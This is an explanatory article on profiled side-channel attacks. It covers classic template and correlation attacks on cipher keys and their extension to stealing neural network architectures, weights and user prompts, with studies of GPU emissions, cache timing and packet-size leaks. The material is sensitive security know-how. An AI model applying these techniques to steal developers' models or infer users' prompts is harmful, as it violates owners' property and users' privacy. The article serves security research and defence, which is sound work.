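# Profiled side-channel attacks as a model for extracting secrets from deployed AI models

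## Deployed models, their secrets and who can observe them

A profiled side-channel attack recovers a secret, originally a cipher key, from the physical behaviour of the device that uses it. The attack has two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker records a device they control, whose secret they know, and learns how its power use or electromagnetic emission depends on that secret. In the attack phase, they record someone else's device and apply what they learned. A non-profiled attack uses only recordings of the target device and an assumption about how its hardware leaks. Cryptographers have studied both kinds of attack for more than twenty years. More recently, researchers have applied them to artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, where the secret can be the model itself, its training data or the text its users type.

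### What a deployed model consists of

A deployed model is a trained neural network in use. Its architecture is the types, sizes and order of its layers. Its weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine what the model computes. Two companies can train the same architecture on different data and get models that behave quite differently.

The training data is the collection of examples the developer used to set the weights. A program repeatedly compares the network's output with the examples and adjusts the weights slightly until the fit is good. The finished model does not store the examples themselves, but pieces of them can survive in the weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) notes that this happens especially when the weights fit particular examples too closely, or when a developer trains an existing model further on a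 small, sensitive dataset.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a network is weighted sums. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, illustrate the operation with three inputs, three weights and one added constant, the bias:

c = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b

Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and the bias is 0.1. Then c = 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The network usually applies a simple function to this sum. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the result is still 0.7. A layer computes many such sums, each with its own weights, and its results become the inputs of the next layer.

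Users never see a model's internal values, but the chip must still process them, and its power draw varies slightly with the numbers it handles. Multiplying 3 by 0.2 can therefore produce a different power recording from multiplying 3 by 0.9. This lets Horváth and colleagues apply methods from cipher analysis to neural networks, with the weights as the secret instead of the key.

A large language model (LLM), the kind behind a chatbot, works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each has an ID number. Software first turns the user's prompt into a list of IDs. The model processes the whole prompt at once and then produces its answer one token at a time. At each step the layers reduce everything so far to a list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns the hidden state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Alhalawani,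 Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, study a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers and whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. With h for the hidden state and W for the final layer's table of weights, the logits are

z = Wh

so every logit is again a weighted sum, now with 2,048 terms, and this one layer uses about 263 million weights.

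The software then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. Some services return only the text, while others also return some of the scores. The device performs the same operations in the same order for every token, with mostly just the numbers changing, and this repetition is useful to an eavesdropper.

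### Secrets of different sizes and owners

| Secret | Whose secret it is | Rough size | Same from run to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Whoever issued or owns the device | 128 bits | Yes |
| Architecture | The developer | About a page | Yes |
| Weights | The developer | Up to trillions of numbers | Yes |
| Training set | The developer, and the people whose records are in it | Up to tens of trillions of tokens | Yes |
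| One prompt | The user | A few words to many pages | No |

Models with published weights give a sense of scale. Moonshot AI's description of *Kimi K3*, released in 2026, summarises the architecture in about twenty lines, including its 93 layers and vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. An engineer would need more detail to rebuild it, but not vastly more. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which at four bits each fill about 1.4 terabytes, as many bits as about 88 billion 128-bit cipher keys. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Companies that keep their models closed publish fewer such figures, but the proportions are probably not very different.

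The weights are also valuable because they are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. Adnan Siraj Rakin, on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*, puts the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Design knowledge leaks more easily than the weights do. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026), some of it can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

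An architecture is often even easier to identify, because most practical systems use some version of a model from an existing family. In those cases, Rakin points out, the attacker mainly has to recognise which one. This is similar to picking from a list. The step has to come early, because every weight-recovery method that Horváth and colleagues reviewed either extracted the architecture first or assumed that the attacker knew it.

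Size is also a poor guide to difficulty because a model with slightly wrong weights may still work perfectly well, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. Many attackers would be content with a functional copy, a model that behaves like the target without having the same weights. Rakin argues that coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs or how many are zero, can be enough to help an attacker train one. In simulations by Horváth and colleagues, however, small errors in the weights of early layers spread to later ones and made layer-by-layer recovery inefficient. Rakin's approach relies on further training to repair such errors, but that training needs data like the victim's, which Rakin concedes an attacker may not have.

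In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn only whether one particular record was in the training set. The secret is a single yes or no, but revealing it can still be damaging. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where merely being in the data has privacy implications.

Unlike the other secrets in the table, a prompt passes through the machine only once. An attacker who wants a key or a weight can record thousands of runs that use the same secret and average out the noise. An attacker who wants another user's prompt may get only one recording, although the model then generates its answer token by token, which gives the attacker more related signal to record.

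### Side channels and output channels

A side channel is an unintended observable effect of a computation that depends on something secret. A trace is one recording of that effect during one run. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions, and limits the term to cryptographic systems. Research on AI models uses the term more broadly and also counts the sizes of encrypted network packets. The output channel is the answers a system is meant to give, including any scores that come with them.

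The difference matters most for defence, because an engineer can in principle close a side channel without changing the answers the service gives. Horváth and colleagues list the standard methods: programs that take the same time whatever the secret, masking (mixing random values into the computation so that power use no longer follows the real data), and shielding around the chip.

Side channels can be removed in principle, but doing so has real drawbacks, mostly in speed. Many processors let two programs run on one core at the same time, which also lets one program observe the other. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, cite a performance loss of 25% to 35% from turning that feature off, though the user still receives the same text.

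A provider can't shield a model's answers from users, because the answers are the service, but it can withhold the logits, add noise to the output or watch for suspicious queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such measures and the trade-off they bring between protecting the model and keeping the service good. A cipher's designers worked to make its output practically useless for finding the key, whereas a model's answers are worth paying for because they reflect what is in its weights.

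### Where models run and what an outsider can record

The smallest networks run on microcontrollers, single cheap chips inside sensors and appliances. Larger ones run on edge GPUs, compact versions of the graphics processors that do most AI computation, in products such as cameras, drones and vehicles. ("Edge" means on the device rather than in a data centre.) Anyone who can get close to such a device can record its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the model inside. The attacker can also be a customer who lawfully owns the device and steals the developer's model from it.

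This setting is the closest to the cipher case. Horváth and colleagues list the usual assumptions, including that the attacker has a profiling device identical to the target. For a mass-market product, that may mean buying a second one. Portability, meaning whether a profile learned on one unit works on another, is a separate question. According to Rakin's summary of the results, researchers have recovered the architecture and weights of simple networks from such devices.

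People increasingly run language models on their own computers, often for privacy. This keeps the text off the network, but Alhalawani and colleagues still recovered generated words from the emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Another program on the same computer can also observe the model, without a probe. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory in which programs compete for room. By timing its own memory accesses, a program can infer which parts of the cache another program has just used. Weiss and colleagues exploit the last step of text generation, in which software looks up each token's ID in a table to find its letters. Different tokens are stored in different places in the table, so the lookups leave different patterns in the cache.

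Their set-up also changes the two-phase scheme. The spying program can send its own prompts to the model on the victim's machine and see the replies, so it can collect labelled traces there. Because it profiles the target directly, the profile does not need to be portable between devices.

In a shared cloud server, several customers' programs run on the same processors. An ordinary customer can run a program beside the victim's but cannot get a probe near the machine (the cloud company's staff could). Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks of this type that use the shared cache or the delays when a GPU switches between customers' work. Serving software can also leak information through response times. To save time, it may keep the processed openings of earlier prompts, so a new request that starts with the same text gets its first token sooner. An attacker who times the response can then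 learn that somebody has already sent that opening. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the time difference grows with the length of the shared text and shrinks on faster GPUs, and that load on the server can hide it.

Most people reach the largest models over the internet, through an app or an API (a programming interface that accepts a request and returns an answer). Someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, cannot read the encrypted words but can see the size and timing of each packet. Chatbots send their answers piece by piece as they produce them, so these sizes and times form a pattern. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to identify a prompt's topic from this pattern.

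An API customer sees the model's answers unencrypted. Zhao and colleagues describe this as black-box access, in which the customer can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the architecture or weights. NIST lists membership inference and model extraction, the attempt to learn a model's architecture or weights, among the attacks that need only queries. The provider does not sell copies of the secret model, so the attacker cannot buy one to study as they could buy a second device. They can instead train their own models, called shadow models, on data they know and study those.

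So the attacker's position determines what they can record and what they can practise on. Someone who buys a camera can practise on an identical one, but an API customer has only a substitute, and how closely it resembles the target is uncertain.

The two-phase attack on ciphers suggests that profiling should work well when the attacker can obtain a faithful copy of the target and the secret is one of a short list of possibilities, as a familiar architecture or an expected word may be. It gives less reason to expect success against trillions of weights, and Rakin concludes that no existing side channel reliably recovers weights at the scale of large language models. The prediction is harder to make when the attacker observes the model's answers instead of its emissions, because a shadow model imitates the target's training, while a profiling device reproduces its hardware.

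## The original case: recovering a cipher key with a profile from another device

The messages a good cipher encrypts reveal nothing useful about its key, but the time a chip takes to run the cipher and the current it draws can reveal the key. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher published a way to recover keys from how long the computation took. Picek (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, counts that paper as the first academic publication on side channels. In 1999 Kocher and two colleagues published a way to recover keys from power consumption.

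The early power attacks took two forms. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the key from the shape of a single trace. This works when the chip does visibly different things for a 0 and a 1 in the key. In differential power analysis, the attacker records many runs that use the same key on different data, then guesses a small part of the key. The attacker uses the guess to predict whether a certain bit inside the computation was 0 or 1 in each run, and sorts the traces into two groups by the predicted value. If the guess is right, the averages of the two groups differ at the moment the chip handles that bit. If it is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the averages are usually much the same. The method needs many traces under one key because it relies on averaging to remove noise.

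A designer could therefore try to protect a device by limiting how often it uses the same key. *Template Attacks*, a 2002 paper by the IBM researchers Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, showed that this can fail. Their main example was RC4, a cipher that mixes its key into a 256-byte table at the start and then runs without further input, so an attacker may get only one recording of the mixing. On the chip they tested, single recordings made with different keys looked as similar as recordings made with the same key. Clear differences appeared only when several dozen recordings were averaged.

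Chari and colleagues solved this with a profiled attack. They took recordings from an identical device that they could program, and modelled how the recordings, including their noise, varied for each key value. Earlier attackers had tried to average the noise away. Modelling it instead yielded much more information from a single recording.

### Building and using a template

A template is the probability distribution of the leakage for one possible value of the secret. Attackers usually assume a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. At a single moment in the trace it needs only two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs the controlled device many times with each known value (Chari and colleagues typically made about a thousand recordings per value) and calculates both numbers. In the attack phase, they measure the target at the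 same moment, get some reading x, and calculate how likely each template makes that reading:

p(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

With several traces the attacker multiplies the likelihoods, or more conveniently adds their logarithms. The value with the highest total is the best guess.

Suppose there are only two candidate values. The first leaks with a mean of 4 and the second with a mean of 5, in arbitrary units, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Most of the formula then cancels when the attacker compares the two, and each trace adds x − 4.5 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the second value. Readings above the midpoint count for the second value and readings below it count for the first. Three traces of 4.9, 4.6 and 5.2 contribute 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, which makes 1.2. Since e to the power of 1.2 is about 3.3, the odds are 3.3 to 1 for the second value, provided the attacker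 had no reason to prefer either beforehand. (Some tests of whether a record was in a model's training data use the same kind of ratio.)

If the second value is the true one, the traces average 5 and contribute an average of 0.5 each. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to a log-likelihood ratio of about 6.9, so the attacker needs about 14 traces on average. After 14 traces, the total will still favour the wrong value about 3% of the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, each contribution is a hundred times smaller and the attacker needs about 1,400 traces.

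All of this assumes that the target leaks exactly as the profiled device did. When it doesn't, the attacker faces the portability problem, and a constant offset is its simplest form. Suppose the target reads 0.5 higher, perhaps because of a small difference in its power supply. Traces of the first value now average 4.5, which is exactly the midpoint, so they carry no evidence on average and recording more of them doesn't help. Traces of the second value average 5.5, which makes the attacker more confident in that value than they should be. An offset of 1 would be worse, because traces of the first value would then average 5 and recording more of them would make the attacker more confident of the wrong answer.

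A real trace has hundreds or thousands of points, and the noise at one point is often correlated with the noise at another. Suppose the two values have different means at one point, as before, but the same mean at a second point. The attacker can't learn anything about the secret from the second point alone. But if fluctuations in the power supply move both points together, the attacker can use the second to estimate how much of the reading at the first is noise. With one trace and only the first point, the attacker would pick the wrong value 31% of the time. If the noise at the two points has a correlation of 0.9, using both cuts the error rate to about 13%.

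With many points, a template therefore consists of a list of means M and a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the noise at each pair of points varies together. When two templates share the same Σ, the error rate for a single trace is

error = ½ erfc(Δ / 2√2), where Δ² = (M₁ − M₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (M₁ − M₂)

Here Δ is the distance between the two templates measured in units of noise, and erfc is a standard function that shrinks rapidly as Δ grows.

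Including the covariances made the RC4 attack much more accurate. Chari and colleagues used 42 points from the part of the trace that depended on one key byte. When they treated the points as independent, they misidentified up to 35% of recordings for keys that differed in only a few bits. When they included the covariances, they identified the right byte from one recording 99.3% of the time, averaged over ten bytes chosen because they were hard to tell apart. They estimated a success rate of about 95% across all 256 possible bytes.

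An attacker who must get every byte right would still fail fairly often at 95% accuracy per byte. So Chari and colleagues also tried keeping every candidate whose likelihood was close to the best one's. They estimated that this would retain the right byte 98.7% of the time and leave 1.3 candidates on average. The attacker can then discard wrong candidates using the next part of the trace, which depends on the earlier key bytes as well as the new one.

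### Why AES suits the attack

Most later experiments attack AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic. An AES key commonly has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, more than any attacker could build templates for. But at the start of an encryption the chip handles each of the key's 16 bytes separately, so the attacker can recover the key one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, which leaves only 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates to score.

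The chip first combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key using XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ. It then looks up the result in a fixed table, the S-box, and stores the answer. Suppose the message byte is 11110000 and the key byte is 10100011. XOR gives 01010011, and the table's entry for that is 11101101. The attacker knows the message and the table, so for any guess at the key byte, they can compute the value the chip would have stored if that guess were right.

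In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) attack this stored value because the table makes wrong guesses, even nearly correct ones, easy to tell from the right one. For example, if the attacker guesses 10100010, which is wrong only in the last bit, the predicted entry is 00000000 instead of 11101101.

The attacker can build the templates for the 256 possible table entries, and use them whatever the target's key is. If tᵢ is the i-th trace, mᵢ the message byte in that run and S the table, the score of a key guess k is

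score(k) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | S(mᵢ ⊕ k))

where ⊕ stands for XOR. A wrong guess will sometimes predict a value that happens to fit a trace well. As the messages vary, only the right guess goes on fitting.

The attack doesn't have to narrow every byte of the key to a single candidate, because the attacker can test a complete key by encrypting a known message with it. If two candidates remain for each of the 16 bytes, there are 65,536 possible keys, and an ordinary computer can try them all almost instantly.

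### Neural networks as profiles

A neural network can replace the templates. The attacker trains it on traces from the controlled device, each labelled with the value the chip was handling. Given a new trace, the network outputs a probability for every possible value. The attacker then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the target's traces, as before. *Deep Learning-based Physical Side-channel Analysis*, a survey by Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023), dates the first use of deep learning for this purpose to 2016 and counts 183 papers on it up to the time of writing.

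The main advantage of neural networks is that the attacker no longer has to assume a Gaussian distribution or choose the useful points by hand. Some defences insert random delays so that the same operation happens at a different moment in each run, and a template tied to fixed points stops working. A convolutional network, a type developed for images, can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Bhasin and colleagues cite one that recovered a key from a chip with random delays using only three traces from the attack phase. According to Picek, Perin and colleagues, networks can also break chips protected by masking. However, choosing the network's size, structure and training settings takes a good deal of trial and error, and poor choices can make the attack fail.

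A template attack is the best possible attack when the attacker has unlimited profiling traces and the noise is Gaussian. Real attackers have limited traces and noise that is less neatly Gaussian, and under those conditions neural networks often do better.

A network can be useful even if it is nearly always wrong about a single trace. Guessing among 256 possible values is right 0.4% of the time, and a network that does only slightly better still gives the correct key byte a small advantage that accumulates over many traces. Researchers therefore tend to report the correct byte's rank among the 256 candidates, where rank 0 means it scored highest and guessing gives an average rank of 127.5.

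### What happens on a different device

For years most researchers profiled and attacked the same device. The original 2002 paper did so too, according to *Template Attacks on Different Devices* (Choudary and Kuhn, 2014). This saves work, but it leaves out the main difficulty a real attacker would face, which is using a profile from one device to attack another. The omission also matters for product testing, because Bhasin and colleagues report that certification laboratories routinely assume an attacker who owns a clone of the target device.

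Choudary and Kuhn built four boards with the same model of microcontroller, recorded about 786,000 traces from each, and later recorded one of the boards again. Profiles from one board worked far worse on another, mainly because of a constant offset in the readings, like the 0.5 in the example above. The second recording of the repeated board differed more from its first recording than from those of any other board. Temperature and other conditions on the day seem to have mattered more than differences between the chips. Chips with smaller transistors can vary more, and Choudary and Kuhn cite earlier work on 20 devices in which the attack could fail completely.

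Much of Choudary and Kuhn's remedy was the way they compressed each trace into a few numbers. For instance, using the difference between two points instead of the points themselves cancels a constant offset. With well-chosen compression, they reduced the uncertainty about an unknown byte on a different device to less than 1.5 bits, which corresponds to fewer than three equally likely candidates out of 256.

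Neural networks brought the problem back in another form. Bhasin and colleagues trained networks on traces from four copies of one microcontroller running AES. The best networks needed about three traces to recover the key from the device they were trained on, even when the key was new. On a different device with the same key, they needed seven or more. With a different device and a different key, as in a real attack, they needed slightly more than 60. That is still few, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an old type of chip with little variation between copies and no defences. They also cite an attack that always succeeded on the wireless keyboard it was profiled on but succeeded only 28% of the time on another.

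The cause was that the networks had overfitted to details peculiar to the training device. Researchers normally check for overfitting by testing a network on traces held out of training, but if those traces come from the same device, they share its peculiarities and the test doesn't reveal the problem. When Bhasin and colleagues tested on another device during training, training for longer barely improved the results. Training on a mix of traces from two devices helped much more. In the best cases, it reduced the number of traces an attack needed from over 20 to two, although one of the three combinations they tried improved only a little.

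In electromagnetic attacks, the position of the probe also matters, and the attacker can't reproduce it exactly on a second device. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, tested this with two laboratories, in Munich and Zurich. Each laboratory used its own equipment to record traces from its own copy of the same microcontroller. Bursztein and colleagues trained a network on one laboratory's traces from many probe positions and tested it on the other's. The network did clearly worse than on the training chip, but it still detected the secret values over part of the second chip.

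Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. The team trained a network on about five times as many traces, all from the single best position. On the same chip, this network did better at that position but worse everywhere else, and on the other laboratory's chip it found significant leakage at only one position. Bursztein and colleagues also tried an existing public dataset, measuring how highly the network ranked the correct value after a single trace. Training on one position gave an average rank of 68 on a second copy of an 8-bit chip, and the best combination of positions improved this to 18. For a 32-bit chip, the rank improved only from 91 to about 71, and two of the combinations did no better than guessing.

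A profile from several devices can still fail if all of them differ from the target in the same way. In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) profiled up to three boards of one model, then attacked a fourth board of that model and a board of a different design. They recorded the first four boards through weak electromagnetic emissions and the different board through its power supply, which gave a much stronger signal. Their method, s-MDM, trains a generative network on two real boards to produce artificial traces with a wider range of device characteristics. It uses no traces from the target. The table gives the average rank of the correct key byte at the end of the attack, with ranges across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

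| Profile trained on | Fourth board of the same model | Board of a different design |
|---|---|---|
| One board | 18.4 | 17 to 36 |
| Two boards | 0, after 586 traces | 1 to 235 |
| Three boards | 0, after 109 traces | 146 to 244 |
| Two boards plus artificial traces | 5.7 | 0.4 to 3.3 |

When the target was a board of the same model, each additional real board used for profiling helped, and artificial traces were a poor substitute for a third one. On the different design, the profile from three boards did worse than guessing. The example with the large offset would lead one to expect this, since a consistently wrong profile pushes the right answer down the list. Adding artificial variety solved most of the problem. Sayadi and colleagues tested only one board of a different design, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that an attacker who can't get a true copy may do better with a deliberately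 broad profile than with a precise one.

### Correlation analysis, which needs no profile

*Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004) sets out correlation analysis, which is a non-profiled attack, so the portability problem doesn't arise. The attack's assumption about how the hardware leaks is called a leakage model.

The usual assumption follows from how chips work. Most of the current that depends on the data goes into switching bits from 0 to 1 or back, so consumption should rise with the number of bits that change. This number is called the Hamming distance. If a chip replaces the value R with the value D, Brier and colleagues model the power W as

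W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

where H counts the ones, a is a constant, and b covers everything else, including noise. If R is zero, the distance is just the number of ones in D, called its Hamming weight. The table entry 11101101 from the AES example has a weight of 6, and 00000000 has a weight of 0.

For each of the 256 guesses for a key byte, the attacker predicts the weight for every trace and calculates the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. Suppose four traces read 7.4, 4.1, 6.2 and 5.5. The correct guess gives weights of 6, 2, 5 and 3, and a wrong guess gives 0, 4, 5 and 3. The correlation is 0.97 for the correct guess and −0.64 for the wrong one. With only four traces, some wrong guess among the 256 would probably correlate well by chance, so real attacks use more. Brier and colleagues found that a few hundred traces were usually enough for a workable estimate. *Application-Specific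 Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a survey by Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), describes an attack that recovered a complete AES key from 1,500 traces.

Adding a constant, such as 0.5, to all four readings would not change the correlations, because correlation depends only on whether the readings rise and fall with the predictions. The method fails if the leakage model is badly wrong, and it weakens when the attacker can predict only some of the bits. On a 32-bit chip, predicting only 4 of the bits should reduce the correlation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

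Correlation analysis also depends on known data that change from run to run. Choudary and Kuhn targeted a single secret byte that the chip loaded from memory without combining it with other data. Any guess at such a byte gives the same predicted power consumption for every trace, so the predictions have no variation to correlate with the measurements. RC4's key mixing poses a similar problem, since it takes no outside input and the attacker may see it only once, but a profile works in both cases.

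Recent work combines the two methods. Bursztein and colleagues also attacked a chip with a dedicated AES circuit, which leaks much less than AES in software. Correlation analysis and a neural network each did poorly alone. They then had the network predict how many bits had changed in each byte from each trace, and used these predictions as cleaner traces for correlation analysis. With a network trained on one chip, they recovered the full key from another, although this took about 660,000 traces and worked at only a few probe positions. *Neural Leakage Model* (Yap, Bhasin and Zhang, 2025) instead replaces the assumed leakage model with a network trained on profiling traces. This gave the first known success for correlation analysis on CHES2025, a particularly noisy public set of traces.

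### Six conditions for success

The attack on cipher keys works as well as it does because six conditions usually hold.

1. The attacker has a faithful copy of the target. Owning the same model of chip is a good start, but the conditions of the recording have to match as well, or the profile has to be broad enough to cover the difference.

2. The attacker knows the labels. Because they set the key on their own device, they can calculate exactly which value the chip was handling in every profiling trace. Chari and colleagues suggest a defence that removes this knowledge: the device mixes random numbers into its computation, and its owner can't choose them.

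3. The secret divides into small parts that the attacker can recover separately. If every part of the leakage depended on all 128 bits of an AES key at once, even a perfect copy would be useless, because nobody could profile 3.4 × 10³⁸ values.

4. The relation between secret and leakage is stable. The same value has to leak in much the same way each time, at a moment in the trace that the attacker or their network can find.

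5. The attacker can observe the same secret repeatedly. A very good profile may need only one trace, but most attacks add up weak evidence from many, and a key stays the same from one encryption to the next.

6. The attacker can check the answer cheaply. If 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain for each of the 16 key bytes, that leaves 24 bits in all, or roughly 17 million possible keys. A computer can test that many in seconds against one known message and its encrypted form, and only the right key will match.

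## Recognising a model's architecture from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions

The architecture is probably the secret in a deployed model that best suits a profiled attack, because engineers build most networks from the same few publicly available types of layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image to pick out patterns. A pooling layer shrinks the result, for example by keeping only the largest number in each small square. A linear layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs, and Transformer layers do most of the computation in language models. Anyone can run these layers on a retail graphics card and record the card's electromagnetic emissions for each one.

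The attacker can also recover an architecture one layer at a time. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* that a 100-layer network could take about 10⁷⁰ forms even with only five types of layer. That is too many to profile, but an attacker who works layer by layer only has to profile the five types and their settings. Attackers make a 128-bit key manageable in the same way, by splitting it into bytes.

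Layers are easier to observe than key bytes in that they last longer. A chip looks up one byte of an AES computation in about a microsecond or less. ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 main layers, takes about a tenth of a second to run on a fast GPU, or roughly a millisecond per layer. Unlike the bytes of a randomly chosen key, layers also follow design conventions, so knowing one helps an attacker predict the next. For instance, Horváth and colleagues note that a linear layer is unlikely to come straight after a convolutional one, since two linear steps in a row make little sense.

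### Earlier attacks on simpler chips

On a microcontroller, an attacker can sometimes read the architecture by eye from a recording of the emissions. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recorded the emissions of small networks and counted the neurons, the units that each compute one weighted sum. Each neuron appeared as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, which the network applies to the sum. The most common activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averaged 6 microseconds, and the other three they tested averaged at least 185. An attacker can measure such timings beforehand on their own device.

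In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) attacked ordinary processors like those that cloud customers share. Software libraries cut large multiplications into blocks that fit in the cache, so a spying program can count the blocks and work out the dimensions of each layer. In the 2020 version of the paper, Yan and colleagues reported that the attack cut the possible architectures for the image classifier VGG-16 from more than 5.4 trillion to 16. The short list matters because training and checking a single candidate can take hours or days, much longer than testing a key.

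A GPU's emissions are harder to interpret because it carries out thousands of calculations at once. According to Horváth and colleagues, simply counting the layers in a GPU trace is often impossible.

### Profiling five graphics cards

ModelSpy, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, records the radio waves that a GPU emits. Several parts of the GPU, including the clock that drives its memory, emit these waves constantly, and a running network's memory traffic makes them stronger or weaker. Different layers use the memory differently, so the recorded signal rises and falls in steps as the GPU moves from one layer to the next.

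For the profiling phase, the team generated 2,820 architectures with 2 to 152 layers. Some were variants of well-known image classifiers or of BERT, an early Transformer language model, and others were random combinations of layers. They kept 260 architectures for testing, none of which appeared in the training data. ModelSpy therefore had to assemble each architecture from layers it recognised, whereas many earlier attacks could only pick the closest match from a list of complete models. All the networks ran on five consumer Nvidia cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti and 3070, and the newer RTX 4060 and 4060 Ti.

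The difficult part of profiling was labelling the traces. Knowing the key is enough to label a cipher's traces, but someone profiling a GPU also needs to know which layer was running at each moment, and an antenna outside the computer isn't synchronised with the card. Labelling the recordings by hand would have taken far too long.

Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this work by training on a different kind of recording. A standard developer tool, which the attacker needs only on their own machine, can log a GPU's memory traffic and the layer responsible for it. This log has much the same shape as the emissions. The researchers trained a neural network on memory logs from 2,300 architectures, then trained it a little further on real emissions from another 260. Without the memory logs, the share of each recording it labelled correctly fell from 97.6% to 92.5%.

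In the attack phase, the trained network takes a recording of the emissions from the victim's GPU, lasting 0.12 seconds on average, and labels each moment with a layer type. It then estimates each layer's settings, or hyperparameters, such as the kernel size of a convolutional layer.

### Accuracy, distance and walls

On the 260 unseen architectures, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of moments with the right layer and estimated 94.0% of the settings correctly. The receiver was normally one metre from the computer.

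The first figure somewhat overstates the attack's accuracy because it gives more weight to layers that run longer. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the recovered list of layers into the true one. On average, a list of 100 layers needed about 14 corrections. Variants of AlexNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, needed about 5 per 100 and variants of BERT about 9, but ResNet-101 needed 20. Layers that finish quickly, such as those that only add two sets of numbers, were among the hardest to identify.

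Many of these mistakes seem to matter little if the attacker only wants a design that works well. The team reconstructed four image classifiers from electromagnetic emissions, and when trained on the same data as the originals, the reconstructions came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues tested the range on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 unseen architectures. Layer accuracy was about 87% at five metres but 42% at seven. They put the useful range at six metres, and reached more than ten with a larger antenna in a preliminary test. The earlier method they used for comparison was designed for a sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable. Walls made little difference. Layer accuracy was about 96% through wood, glass or concrete, compared with 97.1% in the open. Accuracy for the settings fell most behind concrete, from 88.4% to 85.7%.

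In the tests, the GPU always processed at least 64 images together, which helped the attacker by making each layer last longer. A camera that classifies one picture at a time would give a much shorter recording, and the short layers were already difficult to recognise.

### Using the profile on another card

Xiao and colleagues also trained ModelSpy on one card and tested it on each of the others. The table gives averages over all pairs of cards in each group.

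| Profile comes from | Layers correct | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| The target card itself | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| A different model of the same generation | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| A model of the other generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |

An attacker who doesn't know exactly which card the victim has can therefore still learn a good deal if they get the generation right. But the team doesn't report a test on a second card of the same model, which is the usual situation in attacks on ciphers and the one where Choudary and Kuhn found that profiles could fail. The headline accuracy comes from profiling and attacking the same five cards. Since the profile worked fairly well on a different model of card, it would probably also work on another copy of the same model, but these results don't show that.

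The victim's software mattered about as much as the hardware. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common libraries for running neural networks, can carry out the same layer in different ways. A profile made with PyTorch labelled only 66.9% of moments correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, and a profile made with TensorFlow labelled 82.8% correctly when the victim used PyTorch. Training on both libraries brought accuracy back to at least 95% on each, just as adding more probe positions to the profile had helped in the cipher experiments.

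Some attacks depend even more closely on the software. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) timed individual instructions to recover architectures from inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that even the operating system cannot read. Its accuracy was 94% to 97% with three libraries. The attacker must control the operating system and know which version of the library the victim is using.

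This attack remains mostly untested on large language models. Xiao and colleagues recovered variants of BERT, but for newer language models they show only that the emissions contain recognisable patterns. Operators often spread the largest models over several GPUs, each running a different part and emitting its own signal. The team suggests using several antennas to separate the signals but leaves this to future work.

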